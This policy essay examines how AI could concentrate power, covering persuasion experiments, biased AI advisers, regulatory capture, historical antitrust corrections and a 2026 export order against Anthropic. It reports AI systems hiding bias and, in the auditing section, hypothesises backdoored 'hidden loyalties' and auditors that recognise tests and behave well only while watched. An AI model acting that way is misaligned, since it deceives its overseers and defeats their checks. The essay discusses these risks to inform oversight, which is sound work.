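*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In a follow-up to one experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when they presented a lot of facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

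Persuasive power didn't depend mainly on model size. By the study's estimate, using ten times as much computing power in training would add only about 1.6 points. A small model that anyone can download rose from about 6 points to 9 after training aimed specifically at persuasion, which put it level with a version of GPT-4o. This is mildly reassuring about concentration of power, because the leading developer may not have much of an advantage in persuasion.

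The best evidence on everyday use is much less alarming. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then split them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

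| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Even the 1-point shift could be chance. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group, although the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to give it openings to do so. Those who did receive the arguments moved only slightly more. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

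So a company that altered its chatbot's instructions would have trouble secretly changing how a country votes. Officials are in a different position because they ask about policy as part of their job. A minister who questions an AI about a merger for an hour is closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of recipes and travel plans. But the minister can also consult colleagues and read rival briefings before deciding. Suspicion also seems to help. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which LLMs were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased.

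Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the AI's effect on opinions was unrelated to its effect on actions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had 572 participants, some of whom decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with an AI and some with another person, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The results may differ because signing a petition, unlike donating, costs nothing.

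### Biased advisers

Choosing a supplier may be more like shopping than like forming a political opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which they had secretly marked one title in five as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that favoured sponsored books, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot promoted them, 61.2% did. Telling people about the promotion and labelling the books lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

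Choosing a free book is a trivial decision, whereas procurement officers have to justify their choices in writing. That requirement would add little protection if the same AI wrote both the shortlist and the justification.

The experiment closest to government work is older and used a weak model, GPT-3.5. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans play a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with an AI and then chose a final one. Republicans whose AI had a hidden liberal bias cut the share for public safety by 6.6 percentage points on average. Democrats with a conservative AI cut the share for education by 5.7 points. People who noticed the bias were influenced just as much, though those who knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

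Experts may not be much safer than novices when they use AI. In an experiment with 290 people, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI recommendations made people settle for less evidence, even when their overall accuracy stayed the same. Experts were as susceptible as novices. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy over-relied on AI less often than the general public did. The results may differ because training in how to make decisions with AI protects people while knowledge of the subject doesn't, but the evidence is too thin to be sure.

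An AI adviser can be biased even if nobody intended it. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when models chose activities, some favoured the ones they rated highly themselves and almost never said so in their replies. An official who asks an AI whether its advice is biased therefore learns very little if it says no.

### When only the supplier's AI can check the supplier

Hadshar pointed out that an army may have to rely on the leading developer's own AI to vet the products it buys from that developer. If someone had trained both a new logistics system and the model auditing it to conceal the same secret, the audit would find nothing wrong.

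Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say there is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden loyalty, and that no auditor raises false alarms. The supplier's model would catch 95% of such loyalties if it were honest, but there is a 50% chance that it is in on the secret and would catch none. It therefore catches 47.5% on average. After a clean report, the chance of a hidden loyalty is

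0.10 × 0.525 ÷ (0.10 × 0.525 + 0.90) ≈ 5.5%.

A rival's model that caught only half of hidden loyalties, but was certainly independent, would lower the chance to about 5.3%. So a much weaker auditor can be just as useful if the army can trust it, unless the leader gets so far ahead that independent models catch almost nothing.

Testers could partly get round the problem by planting hidden loyalties in copies of the supplier's system and seeing whether its auditor finds them. They would have to plant loyalties to the supplier, because a compromised auditor might report all other loyalties. The auditor might also recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts, a possibility the British institute is studying.

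Another option is to accept only findings that people or simpler software can verify. A computer-checked proof is ideal because nobody has to trust whoever found it. However, "we found no hidden loyalty" can't be verified this way. Embedded assessors with access to training records might do better, since evidence that someone added a loyalty may be easier to find than the loyalty itself.

### AI as an aid to oversight

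AI could also give a small agency the abilities of experts it could never afford to hire. The forecasting platform Metaculus reported in December 2026 that ten professional forecasters outscored the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025. An agency with 30 staff could ask these bots hundreds of questions a week, such as whether a ministry will still have two AI suppliers next year, and investigate when the answers change sharply.

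The tie is good evidence that AI can forecast events with clear outcomes, but weaker evidence that it can make judgements nobody can settle later, such as whether a safety plan is any good. Baig, Joren and Benton tested such judgements in August 2026 with 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for a coin toss. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

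For now, an overseer could reasonably let AI search contracts, compare a company's claims with its filings and draft questions for a hearing, if people check a sample of the work. It would be much riskier to let AI decide whether the company's answers were adequate.

### Lobbying, election money and job moves

Even officials who understand the evidence may not act on it if they listen too closely to the industry. Under regulatory capture, a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that proving capture requires evidence that the industry tried to shift a policy, that the policy moved away from the public interest, and that the industry's efforts caused the move. In AI, most of the evidence shows only that the industry tried to shift policy.

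AI companies and their backers spend heavily on lobbying and elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light regulation. In 2026 Anthropic gave a group on the other side $20 million, twice the testing centre's annual allocation. But the companies want different things, and candidates with rich backers can still lose, so these sums don't show that anyone bought a policy.

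*Time* reported in 2023, based on documents it had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. The text of the law that the European Parliament then approved didn't treat it that way. Both the request and the text are on record, but any causal link between them is an inference, since other companies and some governments wanted the same thing.

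Governments can also use regulation to pressure companies. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, attended the White House signing of the companies' voluntary safety accord. The next morning he revealed an investigation into several of the signatories, and days later President Trump appointed him to a task force that manages relations with them. Austin suspects that the administration is holding enforcement in reserve to punish companies that slow down. That motive is not documented, although Ferguson's conflict of roles is.

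Staff who move between companies and government are harder to judge, because they bring much of the knowledge that government lacks. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the institute, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest but would not affect any old friendships.

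There is evidence that the hope of a future job can affect decisions. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI testers. A waiting period before testers can join a company they tested would reduce the temptation to favor that company, but would also make testing jobs less attractive to people who already earn far less than they could elsewhere.

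### Do urgent problems crowd out structural ones?

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions attend to visible crises and neglect slow changes in who holds power. Each crisis uses up money and pulls analysts away from long-term work, until nobody is left to notice the slow changes. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures follow from equations that Sahoo chose and that nobody has fitted to the record of a real institution, so they aren't forecasts.

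The basic tendency is better supported. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet the two researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. AI policy has shown a similar pattern. IFP notes that the White House hastily set up a task force only after Mythos was released, despite more than a year of warnings about AI's hacking abilities.

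But governments sometimes act early. Britain founded its institute in 2023, before any AI disaster, after Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three AI companies. Its main subjects, though, are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, and only the last has much to do with concentrated power. A ministry that slowly becomes unable to replace its AI supplier is likely to get attention only if checking for this is somebody's job, because it doesn't give officials a specific event to prevent or someone to call, as a weapon or a hacked hospital does. Sahoo proposes creating budgets for long-term work and barring governments from diverting them during a crisis, which would be worth doing even if the simulation is wrong.

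## Whether correction can arrive in time: lessons from past cases

A legislature that has noticed and understood a concentration of power still needs time to pass a law, defend it in court and get people to obey it. The seven cases below give a rough idea of how much time. In each, an institution eventually imposed a correction.

| Case | Power becomes visible | First serious attempt | Effective remedy | Years | What came after |
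|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1765, gains the right to tax Bengal | 1773, Regulating Act | 1858, the Crown takes over | 93 | Britain rules India until 1947 |
| US railways | About 1870, farmers protest at freight rates | 1871, Illinois regulates rates | 1906, a federal regulator can set maximum rates | 36 | Congress lifts most controls in 1980 |
| Standard Oil | About 1880, refines some 90% of US oil | 1890, Sherman Act | 1911, breakup | 31 | Two large successors, Exxon and Mobil, merge in 1999 |
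| AT&T | 1913, promises to stop buying most rivals | 1949, first lawsuit to split it; 1974, second | 1984, breakup | 71 | A successor company buys AT&T in 2005 |
| Google search | 2009, handles about 80% of US searches | 2011, federal investigation; October 2020, lawsuit | September 2025, ruling on remedies; February 2026, most take effect | 17 | Both sides appeal |
| US intelligence agencies | 1971, burglars expose FBI files | 1975, Church Committee | 1978, law requiring warrants | 7 | Wiretapping without warrants from 2001 |
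| Nuclear weapons | August 1945, Hiroshima | Late 1945, rival bills in Congress | January 1947, a civilian commission takes over | 1.4 | The armed forces regain custody of most weapons by the early 1960s |

The median time between the power becoming visible and an effective remedy is 31 years. In five of the seven cases, most of the delay came after the first serious attempt at a remedy, so slowness to notice the problem was not the main cause.

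These dates involve judgement. The response to Google took 17 years counting from its dominance of search, but just over five counting from the lawsuit. The sample is also biased in two directions. A problem that a regulator fixes in six months rarely becomes famous, which makes institutions look slower than they are. But concentrations that nobody ever corrected have no response time, and leaving them out makes institutions look better.

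### The East India Company

In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company, a London trading company with its own army, the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The company soon governed millions of people for the benefit of its shareholders, some of whom sat in Parliament. Parliament gained its first real control over the company in 1773, when the company ran short of cash and needed a loan of £1.4 million. In return, ministers got the right to see the company's letters about governing India, and Parliament chose the first governor-general.

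The East India Company's charter ran for about 20 years at a time, so Parliament could renegotiate at each renewal. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. But the company went on ruling India until the rebellion of 1857 discredited it, and the Crown took over the following year. Indians still had no way to refuse their new rulers.

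Parliament had leverage over the East India Company because the company needed its money, the renewal of its charter and the protection of the Royal Navy. Governments could keep some of this leverage over AI developers, who still need electricity, chips and export licences. But American companies don't usually have to renew their charters, and a government that relied on a developer's models to run its army would find it harder to withhold anything from it.

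### Railways, Standard Oil and today's comparisons

American farmers in the 1870s often had only one railway within reach, and it could charge them almost whatever it liked. They organised through an association called the Grange, and Illinois began regulating rates in 1871. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't regulate traffic that crossed their borders. Congress created a federal commission the next year, but in 1897 the Court held that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress gave the commission that power in 1906, 35 years after Illinois first acted.

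Standard Oil was just as hard to bring under legal control. Ohio won a case against it in 1892, but its owners later moved control to a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more permissive. The federal government sued in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered the breakup in 1911. By then, new oilfields and rivals had reduced the company's share of refining to about two-thirds.

A Washington Monthly essay on oligarchy credits the reforms of this period and the New Deal to a broad coalition that included journalists such as Ida Tarbell, presidents of both parties, judges and union leaders. It also reports that the richest 1% of Americans increased their share of wealth from 28% in 1870 to nearly 40% in 1916. Wealth therefore became more concentrated during the decades when reformers won their most famous victories.

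The coalition had leverage over the people it opposed because railways needed farmers' freight, factories needed workers, and politicians needed the votes of both. AI that replaced workers would make strikes much less effective, though it wouldn't take away anyone's vote. In *AI Needs a Grange*, Lehrer and de Quesada Covey (2026) want to revive the movement's belief that decisions should be made close to the people they affect. Local control could work well for data centres, because a county can refuse to host one, but it would work less well for internal deployment, because the county has no say in how a company uses its chips elsewhere.

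Correction can go much faster when an outside power imposes it. After defeating Japan in 1945, the United States broke up the zaibatsu, family-controlled groups that dominated Japanese industry. In October 1946, officials trucked away Mitsui's and Mitsubishi's share certificates under armed guard. The *Washington Monthly* essay puts the dismantling at under two years, although the occupiers later softened their approach. It is hard to imagine an outside power doing this to a company in the country with the strongest AI.

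Comparisons between AI and the railways have become popular again. *AI's railroad to corruption*, a November 2026 essay for *Prospect* by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032. That is about 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 2.24% for the railways between 1870 and 1890. Zuckerman's main worry is political corruption. Railways and AI both need so much capital that only a few companies can compete, and in the nineteenth century such companies often kept their monopolies by bribing politicians. Reforms such as the secret ballot came decades later.

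The comparison with the railways is limited because the government financed the transcontinental lines from the start, with loans and land grants, whereas rich companies are paying for most of the AI boom (Thompson, 2025). This gives the government fewer conditions to enforce. The railways also went through several crashes. Wheeler warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a similar crash in AI could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A crash might therefore slow the technology down while concentrating its ownership further.

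The most important difference may be speed. The United States had about 53,000 miles of railway in 1870 and 164,000 in 1890, so the network doubled roughly every 12 years. At that rate, it would have doubled fewer than two times in the 21 years between the Sherman Act and the breakup of Standard Oil.

### AT&T and Google

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. The government sued to split off its equipment business in 1949 but settled seven years later without a breakup. It sued again in November 1974. Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted the Justice Department to drop the case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network, but the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, refused. AT&T agreed to a breakup in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later.

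The case survived because prosecutors could resist a defence secretary, and because a smaller company, MCI, had already used microwave towers to show that competition in long-distance calls was possible. AI would make both conditions harder to meet. The national security argument would be much stronger if an AI company's models helped to defend the country, and a rival like MCI could appear only if the leading company's advantage in capability were small enough to close.

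The Google search case is a good recent test of how quickly American courts can correct a large technology company. According to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026), Google handled about 80% of American searches by 2009. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation in 2011 and closed it in early 2013 without suing. When the Justice Department sued in October 2020, Google's share was 89.2%.

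The trial began almost three years later. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept its monopoly. He announced the remedies on September 2, 2025, about 59 months after the complaint. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that Mehta refused to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser. He also rejected a backup plan that could have forced Google to sell the Android operating system if competition hadn't recovered after five years. Instead, he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals.

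The Department of Justice called these remedies significant and said they would "pry open" a market that had been frozen for over a decade. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) disagrees, partly because Google can still pay Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government. In a separate case about Google's advertising tools, another judge declined to order a breakup in September 2026. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, this was the third failure in three federal attempts to break up a major technology company.

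Most of the search remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, and will run for six years. On the same day, the government and a group of states gave notice that they would appeal for tougher ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google had already appealed the verdict. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides later asked for a hearing as early as December 9. In late October they were still arguing about how to carry out the original order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. So more than six years after the complaint, rivals still don't know exactly what help they will get or for how long.

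The government filed its complaint two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time Mehta chose the remedies, AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. That was one of his reasons for allowing the payments to continue. He also extended some of the remedies to Google's Gemini app and to rival AI companies. Google now argues that he had no legal basis for including AI companies, because their products didn't exist when the conduct he was punishing took place. During a slow case, new competitors can make remedies less necessary, but the remedies can also become harder to apply to the market that matters by the time the case ends.

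The search case needed independent judges and access to Google's contracts, and it continued through two changes of president. AI doesn't directly threaten any of this. The legal route could stay open throughout a rapid concentration of power but still take too long.

### Secret surveillance and the atomic bomb

Institutions can't respond to secret power until someone exposes it. The FBI began COINTELPRO, a programme to disrupt political groups, in 1956. In March 1971, burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent copies to newspapers. *The New York Times* reported in December 1974 that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home, and a month later the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. In 1978 Congress required warrants for most national security wiretaps inside the United States. This correction came seven years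 after the burglary and 22 years after COINTELPRO began.

The Church Committee could read paper files and question the people who had kept them. Sometimes its questions were enough to end a program. The NSA had been collecting telegrams from American cable companies since the end of the Second World War, and it stopped in May 1975, while the committee was investigating. AI could make such programs much harder to discover, because software could read every message without analysts who might later testify. It could also make them easier to discover if the law required AI systems to keep complete records of their instructions and the agencies couldn't delete those records.

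The correction failed after 23 years. Within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to wiretap some communications without the warrants that the 1978 law required. The public learned of this about four years later, in December 2005.

Civilian control of nuclear weapons is the most encouraging case. The army had run the Manhattan Project, and a bill before Congress in October 1945 would have let officers keep a large role in atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against the bill. Congress passed a different one, which President Truman signed less than a year after Hiroshima, and a civilian commission took over on January 1, 1947.

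It helped that everyone could see what the bomb did, that the government already controlled the programme, and that the country couldn't build better bombs without its scientists. All three conditions are weaker for AI. A dangerous capability may be visible only inside one company, private investors own the leading developers, and researchers who threaten to quit have less leverage if AI can do their work.

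Civilian control didn't spread power very widely either. Truman insisted that only the president could order the use of the bomb, and presidents have kept that authority ever since. The AI Now Institute notes that AI boosters present the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as models for government support of AI, but argues that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. The Manhattan Project and the years after it are better evidence that a government can build something quickly than that it can share control of what it has built.

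### The race between growth and response

A response time of five years may be fast or slow depending on what happens during those five years. Suppose a company has some advantage that doubles every *d* months. Over a response time of *L* months, the advantage grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

The table applies this to three of the cases.

| Response time | Growth if *d* = 12 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
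|---|---|---|
| 17 months (Hiroshima to civilian control) | 2.7-fold | 19-fold |
| 59 months (Google complaint to remedies ruling) | 30-fold | about 27,500-fold |
| 109 months (second AT&T lawsuit to breakup) | about 540-fold | about 160 million-fold |

The doubling time matters a lot because it is in the exponent. The deadline for acting before an advantage grows tenfold is *d* × log₂(10) months, or about 3.3 times the doubling time. That is 40 months if the advantage doubles every year and 13 months if it doubles every four months. Of the seven cases, only the nuclear one comes close to the shorter deadline, missing it by four months.

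These numbers are easy to misuse. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, which would give 340-fold growth over Google's 59 months. But that measures what AI can do, and everyone's AI was improving. An advantage is a ratio between one developer and the others. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every four months and its rivals' AI every five, the ratio between them doubles only every 20 months:

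1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20.

Over 59 months, the leader's advantage would grow about eightfold instead of 27,500-fold. If the rivals kept the same pace as the leader, it wouldn't grow at all.

Power also doesn't grow in proportion to capability. A company whose AI can handle tasks 30 times as long doesn't get 30 times as many votes, factories or loyal soldiers. It has to turn capability into power by selling things, persuading people or breaking into systems, and others can resist at each step. But power can also jump, as in the four-person coalition described earlier, where the strongest member became impossible to remove when their power rose from 10 to 13. Large gains in capability may therefore change nothing for years before a small one proves decisive.

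Some kinds of growth can't continue indefinitely. If spending on data centres started at 3.63% of GDP and doubled every year while the economy stayed the same size, it would exceed GDP within five years. Growth that comes from better algorithms doesn't have such an obvious limit, and AI might speed it up. The calculation is most useful for testing a proposed procedure. If a regulator expects to need four years, it should be able to explain why the company's advantage won't grow much in that time.

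### The case that slow adoption leaves time

The best-known argument that society has time is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades.

They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. A better model can appear suddenly, but a company still has to build a reliable product around it, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing the steam engine with an electric motor achieved very little until owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

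Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulation slows them down further. Products also need feedback from real use. Self-driving cars took so long because developers needed millions of miles of experience on public roads, which they couldn't get by running their software faster.

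User counts can make people seem more reliant on AI than they are. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also distinguish capability from power. They expect people to keep control by limiting what AI systems can do without permission, and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

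If this is right, institutions will see power shifting over many years and can correct their mistakes as they go. Narayanan and Kapoor still list concentrated power among the risks that deserve more attention. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that their view doesn't depend on AI capabilities stalling. They also rejected the idea that adoption had been uniquely fast. For example, they cited OpenAI's report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users tried its reasoning models on a typical day until August 2025, almost a year after the first one came out.

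In November 2025 they wrote a joint statement with some of their main opponents, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a very strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The case for having time therefore depends on such a system not arriving and coming into use soon, as its proponents accept.

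This account of adoption fits the historical record well, but a concentration of power may not have to wait for the whole economy to adopt AI. Developers use their own models first, often before release, and they don't need hospitals or factories to do the same. A head of state can order an army to use a system that no careful business would buy. Slow adoption might even make matters worse, because courts and regulators are among the slowest adopters and could be using very little AI while overseeing a developer that uses it for most of its work.

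Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that to gain power in the outside world, a developer still needs customers to buy, officials to sign contracts and utilities to supply electricity, all of which take time. This seems right for economic routes to concentrated power, but it is less reassuring about a power grab, which might need only a few organisations to adopt AI quickly.

### A simulation in which the window closes in 2027

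A 2026 simulation reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It suggests that society can intervene only until around 2027, and its creator gives a 55% to 65% chance of a stable autocracy, or something equivalent, within 20 years.

On one side of the model, AI companies gain economic power as their models improve and replace workers. On the other side, society reacts after a delay. The public becomes aware of the problem about 1.5 years after unemployment becomes visible, and new policy takes roughly another 2.5 years. Meanwhile, the companies use their growing wealth to weaken whatever laws pass:

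net reaction = policy strength × (1 − capture).

For example, if a country adopts half of the controls it needs and corporate influence removes 85% of their effect, society's net reaction is 0.5 × 0.15, or 7.5%. In the simulation, the crisis point is a 60% share of economic power. AI companies reach it in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how quickly AI replaces workers, and society's net reaction at that point is below 8% in all three cases.

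The model's delays are optimistic by historical standards. They are based partly on the six years between public pressure and the enactment of the Sherman Act, but Standard Oil survived for another 21 years after the Act passed. On the other hand, people in the model act only after they see unemployment, whereas California, New York and the European Union passed AI laws without mass unemployment. None of those laws does much about concentrated power.

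The estimate of corporate influence is the weakest part of the model. It relies on the growth of lobbying budgets such as OpenAI's, which rose about sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, but from only about $260,000. OpenAI spent roughly $1.8 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, so growth slowed to less than twofold. More lobbying also doesn't mean proportionally more influence. And the model treats AI companies as one bloc, although in 2026 they were funding opposite sides in elections.

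The model also assumes smooth exponential growth and leaves out electricity shortages. Its creator acknowledges these problems and thinks the dates could be wrong by three to five years. An error that large is longer than the time left in the window, so a legislature can't use the simulation to determine whether it has one year or six. The write-up also says the net reaction can turn negative, but the formula allows this only if capture exceeds 100%.

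The argument behind the simulation matters more than its dates. In past corrections, people organised while they still had leverage. If AI took most jobs, the same losses that made people angry would also remove their leverage as workers. None of the seven cases tests this, because none involved a population that had already lost its economic importance. People would still have votes and courts, but without the threat of a strike to back them up.

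### Acting within days

Institutions can move quickly when they have to. Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank on March 6, 1933, two days after taking office. On March 9 Congress approved his rescue plan within hours, before most members had seen a printed copy, and banks began reopening on March 13. On September 11, 2001, air traffic controllers cleared US airspace of more than 4,000 aircraft in a few hours. Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary block on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI took the service offline there almost immediately. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and allowed them back 19 days later.

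Courts and legislatures can be quick too. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. In December 2024 South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law less than three hours after the president declared it.

Most of these decisions were orders to stop something, and officials already had the staff to carry them out. Roosevelt relied on a 1917 law, and officials from the previous administration had helped prepare his plan. Breaking up a company or building a public alternative takes much longer, because someone has to decide what will replace the old arrangement. Emergency action is therefore more useful for gaining time than for completing a correction.

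Some responses look quick only because they are measured from a late starting point. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a crash in Ethiopia in March 2019. The United States was among the last to act, three days after the crash, because its regulator wanted better evidence. But the response was slow when measured from the first sign of trouble, the crash of another 737 MAX in Indonesia more than four months earlier. The 157 people on the Ethiopian flight died before regulators grounded the plane.

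A faster response can be less accurate. Three days after the attacks of September 11, Congress authorised force against those responsible in a resolution whose main provision was a single sentence. Presidents used it for more than 20 years, including against groups that didn't exist in 2001, and its breadth proved very slow to correct. Emergency powers also usually go to a president or prime minister, which is dangerous if that person is the one gaining too much power.

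How much accuracy matters depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that a company is about to gain dangerous control of a system. If acting by mistake costs *c* and failing to act on a real threat costs *h*, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is 20. If a mistaken two-week freeze does 1 unit of harm, a freeze makes sense when the official is more than about 5% sure. If a mistaken permanent breakup does 20 units of harm, the official should be at least 50% sure before ordering one. A rushed judgement may be good enough for the freeze, provided that it actually ends after two weeks unless a court or legislature renews it.

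## How governments can correct a company that has become too powerful

A temporary freeze is one of several instruments a government can use against a company. The table roughly compares seven of them, based mostly on American and European law.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Speed | Strength | How easily undone | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders and export controls | Existing national security law | Days | Can take a model offline | Very easily | The president and cabinet |
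| Licensing | Needs a new law in the US | Years to set up, then weeks per model | Can block a release | Single decisions easily, the whole system rarely | The licensing agency, and companies that can afford to comply |
| Fines and market restrictions | EU AI Act | Months or years | Fines are weak, sales bans strong | Easily | European Commission |
| Competition law | Existing law | Months for interim orders, years for final ones | Up to a breakup | A breakup is hard to undo | Courts and rivals |
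| Utility-style regulation | Needs a new law | Years | Controls prices and access | With difficulty | The regulator and often the company itself |
| Supervision of corporate structure | State charity and company law | About a year | Can change who controls the board | With difficulty, once investors have bought in | State attorneys general |
| Public ownership | Usually a new law, plus compensation | A day to several years | Complete control | By selling the company | The government of the day |

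### The order of June 12

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for voluntary testing of the most capable models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, classified tests of a model's hacking abilities determine whether the order's framework covers it.

Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a much stricter rule on one company. He signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The fullest account is *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules. An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models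 could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The licence requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government didn't publish the letter. Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

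On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on an AI protocol. But in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

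The order was fast, strong and easy to reverse, but its legal basis was uncertain. The department often sends private letters like this one to restrict sales of chip technology to particular customers. This time it treated an AI model as controlled technology, and use of the model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown considers both steps new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power.

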